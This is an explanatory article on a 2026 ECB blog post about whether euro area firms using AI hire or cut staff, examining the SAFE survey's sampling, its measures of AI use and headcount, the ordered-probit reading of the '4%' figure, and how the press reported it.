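# The 2026 study by European Central Bank economists on AI and hiring in the euro area

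## What the ECB economists reported in March 2026

On 4 March 2026, Laura Lebastard and David Sondermann, two economists at the European Central Bank (ECB), reported that artificial intelligence (AI) was not yet replacing jobs in the euro area. Their post on the ECB's blog, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lebastard and Sondermann, 2026), compared firms that use or invest in AI with firms that do not. It used data for the second and fourth quarters of 2025 from the Survey on the Access to Finance of Enterprises (SAFE), which the ECB and the European Commission run regularly among euro area firms. About 5,000 firms took part, a number the ECB corrected from 3,500 on the afternoon of publication.

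The two economists reported in the post that firms using AI to any degree did not differ significantly from non-users in creating or cutting jobs, after allowing for size, sector, country and business conditions. Firms that make significant use of AI, the highest level in the survey, were about 4% more likely to take on additional staff. This figure measures the chance that headcount rises, not the number of jobs added. Firms that invest in AI were nearly 2% more likely to take on additional staff than firms that do not. The economists warned that the longer-term effect is less clear, because AI has not yet significantly transformed how firms produce and they expect that to change.

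The post does not set out an ECB position, and the blog carries a notice that its entries express their authors' views and not necessarily those of the ECB or the Eurosystem (the ECB and the national central banks of the euro countries). Lebastard and Sondermann work in the part of the ECB that studies the supply side of the economy and the labour market. Their short post has three charts and three footnotes, one of which sets out the regression. A June 2026 article in the ECB's *Economic Bulletin* cited the result alongside academic papers for the modest claim that firms with high levels of AI adoption or AI investment are more likely to employ additional staff.

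### Why a central bank studies hiring

The ECB sets interest rates for the whole euro area. Its main task is to keep prices stable, which it defines as 2% inflation over the medium term, and unlike the US Federal Reserve it has no employment goal of equal rank. It still watches jobs closely, mainly because employers raise wages when workers are scarce and pass some of the cost on in prices. In *Low unemployment, plenty of labour*, a post that appeared on the same blog five days later, Arce and Sondermann (2026) described slack in the labour market (roughly, available labour that employers are not using) as "a key input" into the assessment of wage growth. Unemployment in the euro area was near a record low at the time, and they argued that the unemployment rate alone gave too narrow a picture. They also looked at firms' hiring intentions, among other things.

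The ECB also cares about jobs because its own decisions can reduce employment. Isabel Schnabel, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, argued in a speech on 6 March 2026 that a central bank with a single mandate "is not indifferent to employment outcomes". She cited the ECB's recent decision to begin loosening policy while domestic inflation was still elevated, because keeping policy tight for too long would have needlessly risked weaker growth and higher unemployment.

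AI could reduce the demand for workers, which would weaken wages and spending. It could also let firms produce more at the same cost, which could slow price rises even with everyone in work. Mistaking one effect for the other could lead a central bank to set the wrong interest rate, so central banks have a practical interest in whether firms that adopt AI are growing or shrinking.

### Three ways AI can change a firm's headcount

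Economists usually separate three effects, which can all occur in one firm at the same time. Suppose a bookkeeping firm has ten employees and 100 clients, so each employee looks after ten clients.

The firm buys an AI tool that reads invoices and enters them in the accounts. Each employee can now handle 12.5 clients, so the same 100 clients need only eight people. This is displacement, in which AI does work that employees did and the firm needs fewer of them. Displacement doesn't require dismissals, since the firm may just leave the next two vacancies unfilled.

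The tool also makes mistakes, and it produces figures on each client's business that nobody had time to compile before. The firm hires one person to check the entries and turn the figures into advice. Economists call this complementarity, meaning that AI makes employees more useful or creates tasks for them, so the firm wants more employees.

Finally, each set of accounts now costs less to prepare, so the firm lowers its fees and grows from 100 clients to 150. At 12.5 clients per bookkeeper, it needs twelve bookkeepers, four more than it would need for 100 clients. Those four extra jobs are the scale effect, the hiring that follows because AI lets a firm sell or produce more.

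The firm ends with thirteen employees (ten, minus two, plus one, plus four). If no new clients had come, it would have ended with nine. A survey that asks only whether headcount rose, fell or stayed the same would record a rise in the first case and a fall in the second, but in neither case would it show how many jobs displacement had removed. So even if AI caused the changes in headcount at the firms in SAFE, a positive average means that the other two effects have at least offset displacement, not that displacement is absent.

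Lebastard and Sondermann use both job-adding effects to explain the hiring. Firms may need new people to implement and support AI while the old production process keeps running (complementarity), or they may be using AI to scale up faster. The economists are right to introduce these explanations with "perhaps", because the survey does not show what kind of workers the firms hired.

### The debate the post entered

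The two economists introduce their question by citing reports that AI contributed to thousands of job cuts at American companies "like Amazon and Target". These are weaker examples than they look. Bloomberg's *Job Cuts From Amazon to Target Flash Warning for US Labor Market* (2025) listed AI as Amazon's explanation for cutting 14,000 corporate jobs, but Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2025 that neither AI nor the company's finances had caused the cuts. "It's culture," he said, in remarks that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) recalled when Amazon announced a further round in January. Target eliminated about 1,800 corporate positions, and Fortune (2025) reported that its chief operating officer said "too many layers and overlapping work" had slowed decisions.

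Broader counts also have the defect of relying on the employer's word. The *Challenger Report* (2026), a monthly tally by the American outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, found that employers had cited AI for 54,836 announced job cuts in 2025, or 5% of the total. In January and February 2026 they cited it for 12,304, or 8%, but they attributed about three times as many of that year's cuts to market and economic conditions.

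Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published an imagined account of 2028 in which AI replaces workers, the displaced workers spend less, and companies respond to falling revenue by replacing still more of them. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) linked a 1.7% fall in the Dow Jones share index on 23 February partly to this account and partly to uncertainty over tariffs. Three days later Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, announced that it would lay off more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees, saying that "intelligence tools" let a smaller team do more. *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reported that Block's shares rose by over 20% before trading opened the next day.

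A market reaction like that gives executives a motive to mention AI whether or not it explains the layoffs. Bloomberg's *Dorsey's 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) described critics' charge that companies present ordinary cost-cutting as technological progress. Such announcements therefore cannot establish how much displacement is occurring. That is a good reason to compare changes in headcount at firms with and without AI, as Lebastard and Sondermann did, instead of asking firms to explain their layoffs.

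The German insurer Allianz had named AI as a reason for job cuts, and more than a quarter of German companies expected AI to lead to cuts within five years, according to the ifo Institute's *A Quarter of Companies in Germany Expect Job Cuts* (2025).

On 26 February, the day of Block's announcement, the ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, appeared before the European Parliament's economic committee in Brussels. Markus Ferber, a German member, asked whether AI might raise productivity enough to reduce inflation pressure and allow lower interest rates, an argument then circulating in the United States. According to the official transcript, the European Parliament's *Monetary Dialogue with Christine Lagarde, President of the European Central Bank* (2026), Lagarde replied that AI was already raising productivity in Europe, including at small and medium-sized firms. She put the effect on the labour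 market under "what we don't know yet". She added that "we are not yet seeing consequences in terms of the labour market", nor the waves of redundancies that people fear, and promised that the ECB would be "extremely attentive".

The headline of Reuters' *ECB sees no wave of AI-led layoffs yet, Lagarde says* (2026) carried only the second half of that answer. The order matters a little because Lagarde had just called the question open, and she offered the absence of visible layoffs as the state of the evidence on it. She cited "the literature", not the SAFE results her staff published six days later. She was talking about mass redundancies in the economy, while Lebastard and Sondermann compared hiring across firms, so the two claims are compatible but neither proves the other.

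### How the press reported the post

The same few paragraphs contain a finding of no difference and a finding of extra hiring, so reporters could choose either as their story. Koranyi (2026), in *AI may be creating instead of destroying jobs for now*, a Reuters report from the day of publication, chose the extra hiring and handled it carefully. He identified the source as a blog post by two staff economists, noted that it was not necessarily the ECB's view, and ended with the warning about longer horizons. The version published by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, *AI may be creating instead of destroying jobs for now*, kept the words "ECB blog" in the headline.

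The news agency AFP led with the finding of no difference. Free Malaysia Today published AFP's story as *AI not hitting European jobs for now, says ECB*, which still has the uncorrected figure of 3,500 firms, and eNCA published it as *AI not hitting European jobs for now*, which has 5,000. Free Malaysia Today's headline attributes two economists' views to the ECB itself, as does The Brussels Times' *AI not replacing EU workers on a massive scale yet, says ECB* (2026). The Brussels Times made a worse mistake in its first sentence, where it wrote that heavy users of AI are more likely to hire "in the long term", although Lebastard and Sondermann said they were unsure about the long term.

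Other headlines went further than the evidence. The boldest was Tom's Hardware's *AI creates jobs, data from bank survey shows* (2026), an article that also described the heaviest users of AI as "the largest job creators". The post contains no count of jobs. A firm that adds one employee and a firm that adds five hundred both give the survey the same answer, that headcount went up. (To its credit, the article also remarks that the "yet" in the economists' conclusion carries a good deal of weight.)

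Fore (2026), writing for Fortune, called the margins small, but his headline, *European companies using AI are hiring more workers, not cutting them*, applies to all AI users a result that holds only for the heaviest ones. Modern Diplomacy's *ECB Blog* (2026) claimed in its headline that the hiring boost "may outweigh job losses", but the ECB post doesn't compare gains and losses across the economy. It reports that, among the surveyed firms, those using AI to cut labour costs hire less and lay off more, but are too few to cancel the positive average.

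The economists are partly responsible for the causal reading of their results. They wrote that AI-intensive firms "hire rather than fire", titled their charts "Impact of AI use and investment", and concluded that the effects of AI on employment "are currently still positive". They used this causal language to describe a comparison between firms that chose to adopt AI and firms that did not, so a reporter who wrote "AI creates jobs" added little to what they had said.

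Still, the post supports "not yet replacing jobs" far better than "AI creates jobs". The second claim would require evidence that AI caused the extra hiring and that the new jobs outnumber any lost at other firms, and Lebastard and Sondermann showed neither. The first requires only that firms with AI are not, on the whole, shrinking relative to similar firms without it, which is what they found for 2025. It should be qualified with "on average", because a minority of firms adopted AI to save on labour and then did so. The Cyprus Mail used about the right caution when it opened its summary with "no clear evidence yet" that the technology is replacing workers.

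## What the survey counts as AI use, investment and hiring

The ECB and the European Commission launched SAFE in 2009 to find out how firms finance themselves. They added a few questions about AI to two of the 2025 rounds, and Lebastard and Sondermann used the answers. The survey covers a wide range of firms and makes them easy to compare. It provides much weaker evidence on how a firm uses AI and what happens to its staff, because it measures each with a multiple-choice answer from one executive.

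### Who answers, and who is missing

A normal quarterly round covers about 6,000 firms in 12 countries (Germany, France, Italy and Spain, which are the four largest, plus the Netherlands, Belgium, Austria, Ireland, Finland, Portugal, Greece and Slovakia), according to *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area* by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, which gives the fullest account of the AI questions. Interviewers reach most firms by telephone, and the rest answer online. The script, the European Commission and ECB's *Survey on the access to finance of enterprises, 2025 Q4*, has interviewers ask for whoever knows most about the company's financing, such as the owner or the finance director. A finance director is well placed to answer questions about bank loans but, at a firm with 400 employees, may have only a rough idea of how many of them use a chatbot.

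The survey company uses stratified sampling, drawing firms at random from a business register separately within groups defined by country, size and sector. This is essential for including enough large firms. Only 0.2% of euro area enterprises have 250 or more employees, according to the ECB's guide to the survey's methods, *Survey on the access to finance of enterprises* (2025). A simple random draw of 5,000 firms would therefore include about ten of them, whereas the December 2025 round included 383.

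The ECB then weights each group's answers by the number of people who work in it. Large firms made up 8% of the December sample but carry about 30% of the weight. A published figure such as "70% of firms use AI" is therefore closer to the share of workers whose firms use AI than to the share of firms that use it.

A normal round leaves out the smallest euro area countries, which hardly matters because they have less than 3% of the area's employees. The missing sectors are a bigger problem. The ECB excludes banks and insurers, public administration, education, health and social work, agriculture and non-profit organisations.

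Finance is probably the most serious omission for a study of AI, since the OECD classification that Ferrando and colleagues use puts financial services among the sectors where AI matters most. Allianz, which had named AI as a reason for job cuts, is an insurer and so falls outside the survey. Accountants and bookkeepers are included, so the bookkeeping firm in the earlier example could have taken part. Public administration, also excluded, employs many people in clerical work, one of the areas where Ferrando and colleagues, citing the European Economic and Social Committee, see the greatest long-term risk of displacement. If a ministry used AI to avoid replacing retiring clerks, SAFE would not record it. Schools and hospitals depend heavily on in-person work, so leaving them out may make AI's effect on employment, whether positive or negative, look larger than it is across the whole economy.

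Interviewers also end the call if the owner is the only person working in the business. This excludes freelance translators and illustrators, who could lose work to AI without any employer cutting a job. Companies that have closed can't be interviewed, so the survey misses the jobs lost when they closed.

### Sorting out the sample sizes

At least six different numbers of firms are in circulation, and they count different things.

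| Number of firms | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 3,500 | Participants according to the first version of the ECB post |
| 5,000 | Participants after the correction that afternoon |
| 5,367 | Firms in the June 2025 round, which had the investment question |
| 5,067 | Firms in the December 2025 round, which had the question on use |
| About 5,300 | Firms behind the post's regression charts |
| 3,268 | Firms in the December round that used AI to any degree |

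The 3,500 figure matches neither survey round, so readers who see it in a news story can ignore it. The 5,300 figure is larger than the December total, so it cannot be the number of firms behind the results on AI use. It is close to the June total in the ECB's *Survey on the Access to Finance of Enterprises in the euro area* for the second quarter of 2025, so it is probably the number of firms behind the results on AI investment, after a few were dropped for missing answers.

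Ferrando and colleagues report that 2,914 of the 3,268 users fell short of significant use. That leaves 354 firms at the highest level, a figure they do not publish. The finding that such firms are about 4% more likely to add staff rests on roughly 350 companies. That is enough for a comparison across the euro area, but splitting them by country or sector soon leaves only a few dozen firms in each group.

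The same arithmetic explains why the published share of AI users varies. Of the 5,067 firms in the sample, 3,268 use AI, which is 64% if every firm counts once. Ferrando and colleagues put the share at around 70% because they use the weights. About 87% of large firms use AI, compared with some 63% of smaller ones. Large firms make up 8% of the sample but 30% of the weighted total, so combining the two rates gives about 65% without the weights and about 70% with them.

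Lebastard and Sondermann's figure of "two-thirds" appears to come from a third way of counting. They dropped firms that gave no answer and, judging by the counts, 99 firms did not know whether they used AI. Without those firms, the unweighted share of firms using AI is 66%.

### Four levels of use

In December, interviewers first read out a definition of AI that included predictive tools such as machine learning and image recognition, generative tools such as chatbots, and robotic process automation (software that carries out repetitive office tasks). They then asked the executive to assess the firm's use of AI by choosing from no current use, very infrequent or experimental use, moderate use, and significant use.

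The script sets no threshold for any of these in hours, money or share of staff. A two-person design studio that generates images every day could call its use significant, and so could a car-parts maker that uses AI to inspect every item on its production line. A more demanding executive at the same car-parts maker might call its use moderate.

In the ECB's *Survey on the Access to Finance of Enterprises in the euro area* for the fourth quarter of 2025, 27% of firms reported no AI use, 33% infrequent or experimental use, 31% moderate use and 7% significant use, after weighting. Most of the remaining 2% or so did not know. Almost half of users were therefore only trying AI out or using it rarely, which makes it less surprising that users as a whole hired much like non-users.

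Ferrando and colleagues' breakdowns show that the firms most likely to use AI at all are not always the most likely to use it heavily.

| Type of firm | No use | Significant use |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 employees | 41% | 7–8% |
| 250 or more employees | 13% | 7–8% |
| Construction | 34% | 4% |
| Information technology, communications and research | 9% | 28% |
| Up to five years old | About 25% | 15% |

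Size makes a large difference to whether a firm uses AI, but almost none to whether it uses AI significantly. Sector makes a large difference to both. The figure for young firms is somewhat uncertain because they make up only 3% of the sample, or about 150 companies.

Countries also differ on both measures. The share of firms using AI ranges from 52% in Italy to 85% in the Netherlands, and 23% of Dutch firms report significant use, more than three times the euro area average. France's share of users is about average, but only 22% of its firms report moderate or significant use, compared with 47% in Germany. Some of these differences may arise because executives understand words like "moderate" differently in different languages. Lebastard and Sondermann control for country in their comparison, which corrects for this if the difference in understanding is the same for all firms in a country.

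### What separates significant users from the rest

In *What separates firms that use AI intensively from firms that don’t?*, published three months after the post on hiring, another team of ECB economists compared significant users of AI with moderate or infrequent users (Chaloupka, Lalinský and Lopez-Garcia, 2026). They found that significant users draw on more sources of finance and depend more on bank loans. Firms with public shareholders are more likely to adopt AI, but no more likely to move from moderate to significant use.

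They put most weight on competition. Executives who thought more of their competitors had invested in AI were more likely to report significant use themselves. A 10-percentage-point increase in the perceived share of competitors investing went with an increase of about 1.9 points in the probability of reporting significant use. The pattern was strongest in information technology and professional services, and established firms accounted for most of it.

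Chaloupka and colleagues call this peer pressure, but the regression would fit equally well if executives whose own firms use AI heavily assume that other firms do too.

An experiment inside the December round gives better evidence. Executives guessed what share of similar firms had invested in AI, and their guesses were on average about 18 percentage points too low. The interviewers then told a random half of the sample the real figure. According to Ferrando and colleagues, firms given the figure planned to put nearly 2 percentage points more of their investment into AI than the others. News about competitors therefore changes investment plans, though the experiment cannot show that such news leads to heavier use of AI.

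The interviewers asked about planned AI investment after giving out this information, so the average plan is slightly higher than it would otherwise have been. Lebastard and Sondermann use those answers when they compare hiring expectations, but the information should not distort that comparison much because its recipients were chosen at random.

Significant users were also doing better than other firms at the time of the survey. The share of firms whose turnover rose exceeded the share whose turnover fell by 13 percentage points among significant users and 2 points among non-users. Growing firms hire whether or not they use AI, so this difference matters a great deal when interpreting the 4%.

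### Why more firms use AI than invest in it

Lebastard and Sondermann report that two-thirds of firms use AI but only a quarter invest in it. They attribute the gap to cheap, easily available online tools, which let a firm use AI without investing in it. This surely explains most of the gap, since an employee can open a free chatbot in a browser, and a finance director is likely to treat a monthly subscription as a running cost rather than an investment. Investment is much more common among heavier users. Chaloupka and colleagues report that more than 84% of significant users have invested in AI, compared with 33% of moderate users.

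The two shares also come from different questions, asked six months apart. In June 2025, interviewers asked whether the firm had ever invested in AI or was currently doing so. A firm that paid for a forecasting system in 2021 and later abandoned it would count as an investor in June and could truthfully report no use in December. Some of the firms that Lebastard and Sondermann say "invest in AI" may therefore have stopped investing.

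The ECB's own report on the June round gives a higher share of investors than the post's "a quarter": 34% of all firms and 47% of large ones. Weighting explains part of the gap. If large firms carry 30% of the weight, those figures imply that about 28% of smaller firms had invested, and counting every firm equally would lower the total to about 30%. The post does not explain the rest of the gap.

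Firms that had invested in AI devoted an average of 5.6% of their total investment to it over the previous 12 months, according to the ECB. The group that Lebastard and Sondermann found to be nearly 2% more likely to hire therefore consists largely of firms that spent only a small part of their budget on AI.

### What the headcount answer records

To measure hiring, interviewers asked whether the number of employees had increased, remained unchanged or decreased during the current quarter. The question was part of a list that also covers turnover, costs and profit. If an executive offered a number, interviewers had instructions to ask only for the direction of change.

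The answer therefore doesn't show how large a cut or a rise was. A wave of redundancies and a single retiree who isn't replaced both count as a decrease. The answer also covers only the balance of arrivals and departures. A travel agency that dismisses 20 clerks and hires 21 software engineers would report an increase, although AI may have displaced 20 people. If it hired 20 engineers, it would report no change. Lebastard and Sondermann use the term "hiring and firing" for what is actually net hiring, and SAFE has no information on the occupation, age or pay of the people who join or leave.

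The survey's definition of an employee also hides some cuts in a firm's use of human labour. At the start of the interview, executives count everyone who works at least 12 hours a week as one employee, whether part-time or full-time, and leave out freelancers. A firm's headcount therefore stays the same if it cuts its translators from five days a week to three or stops sending work to outside illustrators.

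The answers also cover a period of only seven to eleven weeks. Interviewers called executives between 19 November and 15 December and told them to report only changes since the beginning of October. Many firms would have adopted AI long before October, so the answers leave out any jobs they cut or created in their first months of using it.

SAFE interviewers asked firms by what percentage they expected their workforce to grow or shrink over the next 12 months. In December, the average answer was growth of 1% and the median was zero, according to the ECB. The survey has no equivalent figure for the jobs that firms had already added or cut.

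Ferrando and colleagues report that among significant users of AI, the share of firms whose headcount rose was 25 percentage points higher than the share whose headcount fell. The difference was 2 points for moderate users, 5 for infrequent users and zero for non-users. Hiring did not rise steadily with AI use, since moderate users did slightly worse than infrequent users. These raw figures are not adjusted for differences between the firms in each group.

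### Cases that strain the categories

If the staff of a law firm draft letters with a free chatbot without telling the managing partner, the partner may report that the firm does not use AI, and it will be counted as a non-user. Enough firms like this would make users and non-users look more alike than they are, which is one possible reason why Lebastard and Sondermann found no significant difference between them. This problem is less likely to distort the result for significant users, because an executive is unlikely to overlook AI use on that scale at their own firm.

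Executives may not recognise AI that is built into software their firm already uses. For example, a wholesaler's accounting package may have begun reading invoices automatically after an update. This is AI use by the definition that interviewers read out, but the executive may still think of it as ordinary accounting software. The wording of the question also makes a large difference. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, cites a US example in which 7% of firms said they used AI to produce goods or services, while 17% reported using it when the question covered any business function. SAFE's broad definition and its category for experiments both raise the count, so its 70% is not comparable with figures from narrower surveys.

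Firms can also adapt the AI products they buy. Castellacci describes how the consultancy KPMG connected an AI assistant, which the software company SAP sells to anyone, to its own records of past projects. KPMG trained no model, but its competitors could not buy the resulting tool off the shelf. Castellacci argues that researchers should classify each application separately, because one firm may have several that differ in purpose and origin. SAFE combines them all in one answer, so a firm with a single important system and a firm with twenty minor ones can both report moderate use.

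Executives at a subsidiary answer the survey for the subsidiary alone. If the parent company pays for an AI system that the subsidiary uses to run its warehouse, the executive can correctly report significant AI use and no AI investment.

The hiring result is hardest to interpret for companies that sell AI. Such a company would almost certainly report significant use, and it needs more developers and sales staff when orders rise. In SAFE it looks the same as a haulage firm that hired drivers because AI planned its routes better, although only the haulage firm shows what using AI does to an ordinary employer. Chaloupka and colleagues point out that the sectors with the most firms reporting significant use include the developers and providers of AI tools. Lebastard and Sondermann control for sector, which removes the average difference between technology companies and other firms, but not the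 difference between a software company that sells AI during a boom and one that sells something else.

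## What "4% more likely to hire" means

Executives surveyed in SAFE could say only that headcount was down, unchanged or up. Lebastard and Sondermann derived "about 4%" from those answers with an ordered probit, a statistical model for ranked answers. The figure most likely means that about four more firms in every 100 added staff among significant users of AI than among otherwise similar firms. That is a much larger difference than "4% more likely" suggests in ordinary English.

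### From a hidden tendency to three answers

An ordinary regression needs a numerical outcome, such as jobs added. SAFE's answers have an order but no defined distances between them. The ordered probit therefore assumes that every firm has a hidden tendency to hire, which is a number on a continuous scale and is higher for firms that want more staff.

Two cut-offs divide the scale into three parts. A firm whose tendency lies below the lower cut-off, c₁, reports a fall in headcount. A firm above the upper cut-off, c₂, reports a rise, and any firm in between reports no change. The tendency itself is a sum:

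tendency = b × AI + w + e

AI equals 1 for a firm in the group of interest, such as significant users, and 0 for a firm in the comparison group, so b is the difference associated with AI. The term w is the combined effect of the control variables, such as rising sales. The term e covers everything else, such as a lost contract or an unexpected resignation, and the model treats it as a random draw from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

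A firm grows if its draw of e is large enough to carry it past the upper cut-off, and shrinks if the draw is low enough to leave it below the lower one. With Φ(z) for the share of the bell curve that lies below z, the two probabilities are:

P(up) = 1 − Φ(c₂ − b × AI − w)

P(down) = Φ(c₁ − b × AI − w)

The probability of no change is the remainder. If b is positive, firms with AI need a smaller random term to pass the upper cut-off, so they are more likely to report a rise.

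The middle of the scale matters because firms don't adjust their headcount every time business changes. In *Holding on*, Bodnár, Botelho and colleagues (2025) used SAFE to show that 17% of all firms in the third quarter of 2025 had not cut their workforce although their business conditions had worsened, compared with an average of 13% before the pandemic. Most such firms would presumably answer "unchanged", although they want fewer workers than before.

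AI could have the same hidden effect. If software does a third of two clerks' work and the firm keeps both, the firm's tendency to hire has fallen but its answer has not changed. The model detects this effect only when firms already close to a cut-off cross it.

### What the controls hold fixed

The controls that go into w fall into two groups. The first describes the firm's size and current business:

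- its number of employees
- the changes in its turnover, investment and profitability during the quarter
- the change in its own economic outlook
- its expected investment

The second group consists of fixed effects for country, sector and age, which give each country, sector and age group its own starting level.

Holding these fixed means comparing firms with the same w. For example, a Dutch software company with 30 employees and rising sales is likely to be hiring whether or not it uses AI, so the model attributes to AI only the hiring beyond what is usual for such a company. The model estimates the influence of each control from the whole sample and adds them up, so the comparison doesn't require an identical company without AI. Adding them up assumes that rising sales shift the tendency to hire by the same amount in a Dutch software company as in a Greek hotel.

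Several of the controls are rough. As with headcount, the survey records only the direction of change in turnover, profit and investment, so a firm whose sales grew by 1% counts the same as one whose sales grew by 40%. In the script by the European Commission and ECB, the question about the firm's outlook is in a block on finance, where interviewers can explain that they mean the outlook as it affects external financing. Lebastard and Sondermann say in a footnote that the control for expected investment looks one year ahead, but it probably covers a shorter period, because the question in the December script is about the next quarter.

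Because the model controls for turnover, the 4% leaves out some of the extra hiring that goes with significant use of AI. The bookkeeping firm in the earlier example needed four extra people because AI let it lower its fees and attract new clients. Its turnover would probably have risen too, so the model would compare it with firms that gained business without AI, and b would exclude much of that scale effect. The 4% is the difference in hiring that remains among firms that gave similar answers about their business. Whether AI caused that difference is a separate question.

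### Percent or percentage points

The unit on the economists' chart is "percentage marginal probability of an increase in the workforce", and the note below it explains that the bars show marginal effects for the outcome "increase". For a yes-or-no factor such as significant use, the marginal effect is a subtraction:

marginal effect = P(up) with AI = 1, minus P(up) with AI = 0, for the same w

Subtracting one percentage from another gives percentage points, so the natural reading of "4%" is 4 percentage points, but the chart does not use that term. In the text, the economists wrote that significant users are "about 4% more likely" to take on staff, which most people would read as a relative increase. If 20% of ordinary firms grow, the share among significant users would be 24% with a 4-point increase and 20.8% with a relative increase of 4%.

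Ferrando and colleagues, who worked with the same survey, report similar results in percentage points, which also suggests that "4%" means 4 percentage points. After adjusting for size, sector, country and recent business, they found that significant users of AI were 17 points more likely than non-users to expect higher turnover in the next quarter, and 9 points more likely to expect higher fixed investment.

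The sample size is an even better reason to read the 4% as percentage points. Only about 354 firms reported significant use of AI. In a group that size, a difference of 4 points is about 14 firms, which a survey can just about distinguish from chance. A relative rise of 4% would be a difference of 0.8 points, or three firms, which no statistical method could reliably detect. Lebastard and Sondermann treated the result as a real difference, so they can hardly have meant a relative rise.

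This makes the percentage-point reading very probable, though not certain. The economists published neither a table of coefficients nor the share of comparable firms that grew, and either would settle which reading is correct. The note to the chart is also loosely worded, since it describes some bars as marginal effects and others as coefficients, which are different quantities.

Ferrando and colleagues also estimate, imprecisely, that significant users expect headcount to grow by about 1.1 percentage points more over the following year than comparable non-users do. This figure describes the size of the workforce, not the chance that it grows, and converting one into the other would require knowing how many people each growing firm hired.

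### A worked example

Suppose that among comparable firms without significant AI use, 20% expand, 65% stay the same and 15% shrink. These starting shares are illustrative, not SAFE results.

If w is set to zero for simplicity, 20% of the bell curve must lie above the upper cut-off, so c₂ is 0.842, and 15% must lie below the lower cut-off, so c₁ is −1.036. For the share of expanding firms to reach 24%, the distance to the upper cut-off must shrink from 0.842 to 0.706. The coefficient b is the difference, about 0.135.

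The same b applies at the lower cut-off, so the share of shrinking firms becomes Φ(−1.036 − 0.135), or about 12%. The next table compares this with the relative reading.

| | Expanding | Unchanged | Shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable firms | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Significant users, if "4%" means 4 points | 24% | 63.9% | 12.1% |
| Significant users, if "4%" means a relative rise | 20.8% | 64.8% | 14.4% |

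Under the relative reading, the coefficient would be only about 0.028, roughly a fifth as large. If the true figures resembled the second row, significant users would, in ordinary English, be 20% more likely to grow, since 24 is 20% more than 20.

The relative size of a 4-point gain depends on the share of comparable firms that expanded. If that share were only 10%, a gain of 4 points would increase the number of expanding firms by 40%. The ECB's data portal has series on the headcount question that give the net balance, which is the share of firms whose headcount rose minus the share whose headcount fell. The two shares can't be calculated from the net balance alone, because a balance of 5 could mean that 20% rose and 15% fell, or that 10% rose and 5% fell.

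The example's net balance of 5 is close to a rough estimate for all firms in late 2025, which is about 4 points. That estimate is the average of the balances Ferrando and colleagues report for the four levels of AI use, weighted by the ECB's figures for how common each level is.

The example also shows how much the controls matter. The balance is 5 points among comparable firms and about 12 among significant users, a gap of 7, while the raw gap between significant users and non-users was 25 points. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, because the raw one uses employment-based weights and the economists do not state whether their regression does. Still, if the true shares are similar to those in the example, differences in sales, sector and the other controls account for most of the raw gap.

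One coefficient does not add 4 points to every firm's chances. With b at 0.135, a firm that had a 5% chance of growing would have a 6.6% chance with significant AI use, a gain of 1.6 points. A firm with an even chance would gain 5.4 points. The published 4 must therefore be either an average over firms or the effect for a typical firm, and the economists do not specify which. (They may also have calculated it from the slope of the curve instead of by subtraction. In the example this would give 3.8 points, so the choice hardly matters.)

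### The results for current hiring

Read as percentage points, the main results are these.

| Type of AI firm | Survey round | Difference in the chance that headcount rose |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI use | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Not statistically significant |
| Significant use | Fourth quarter of 2025 | About 4 points |
| AI investment | Second quarter of 2025 | Nearly 2 points |

The economists ran separate regressions for use and investment, so the 4-point and 2-point differences cannot be added for a firm that does both. Most significant users have also invested in AI, so the two results partly reflect the same hiring.

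News reports differed on the comparison group. In Free Malaysia Today's version of AFP's story, heavy users were 4% more likely to hire "than average", while The Brussels Times compared them with occasional users. Lebastard and Sondermann introduce the analysis as a comparison with firms that do not use AI, but they do not name a comparison group in the sentence that gives the 4% figure. For investment, they name firms that do not invest as the comparison group.

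The choice of baseline makes little difference. AI users as a whole hired much like non-users, and most AI users are occasional or moderate users, so the result should be similar whether significant users are compared with non-users or with occasional and moderate users. The average includes significant users, but they are only 7% of firms. If they are 4 points above all other firms, they are 3.7 points above the average.

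Neither the text nor the chart notes give a margin of error. The group sizes and the illustrative shares allow a rough estimate that ignores any survey weights. For significant use, the 95% margin is a little under 4 points either way, so the range would run from just above zero to almost 8 points. For investment, it is about 2 points either way, so the range would start at roughly zero. Ferrando and colleagues use a looser 90% standard in their charts, under which both ranges would be entirely above zero. Weighting the answers would probably widen all of these ranges.

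These numbers are reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that significant users were more likely to grow, and the exact figure of 4 is very uncertain. The ranges for significant use and investment also overlap heavily, so the results don't establish that using AI heavily goes with twice as much hiring as investing in it.

### Why "no significant difference" leaves room for an effect

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large, usually less than one time in 20. When a difference fails this test, the data are consistent with no difference, but also with a positive or negative one.

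For AI use of any degree, the same rough method gives a margin of about 2 percentage points either way. If the economists' estimate was close to zero, the survey could rule out that AI users were 5 points more or less likely to grow than similar non-users, but not that they were 1 point more or less likely.

Significant users make up 354 of the 3,268 firms that use AI, or 11%. Suppose that their chance of growing really is 4 points higher and that lighter use makes no difference. The average difference across all users would then be 11% of 4 points, or about 0.4 points, which is far too small for SAFE to detect. The survey would therefore most likely show "no significant difference" for users as a whole even if the 4-point difference were real.

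In Free Malaysia Today's version of the AFP story, the economists "found no difference" in creating or cutting jobs, without the word "significant". Lebastard and Sondermann found no difference large enough to distinguish from chance. This is good evidence against a big effect on headcount, positive or negative, among AI users in late 2025, but weak evidence about a small one.

### One coefficient for growth and cuts

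The same b appears in the ordered probit's formulas for P(up) and P(down), so a positive b means more firms grow and fewer shrink, and a negative b means the opposite. No value of b can make both growing and shrinking more common, a limitation that matters more for AI than for most subjects.

AI could easily do both, for instance by helping some firms win customers while letting others run with fewer clerks. In the example, 20% of comparable firms expand and 15% shrink. If 26% of AI users expanded and 21% shrank, 47 in every 100 would change their headcount instead of 35. But the six extra firms that grow would raise b and the six extra that shrink would lower it, so the ordered probit would estimate b at almost exactly zero. An economist who looked only at b would report no difference between AI users and other firms.

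Nothing in the post indicates that this happened in SAFE, but the lack of a significant difference among AI users doesn't rule it out. The net balances Ferrando and colleagues report can't rule it out either, because extra growth and extra cuts cancel out there too.

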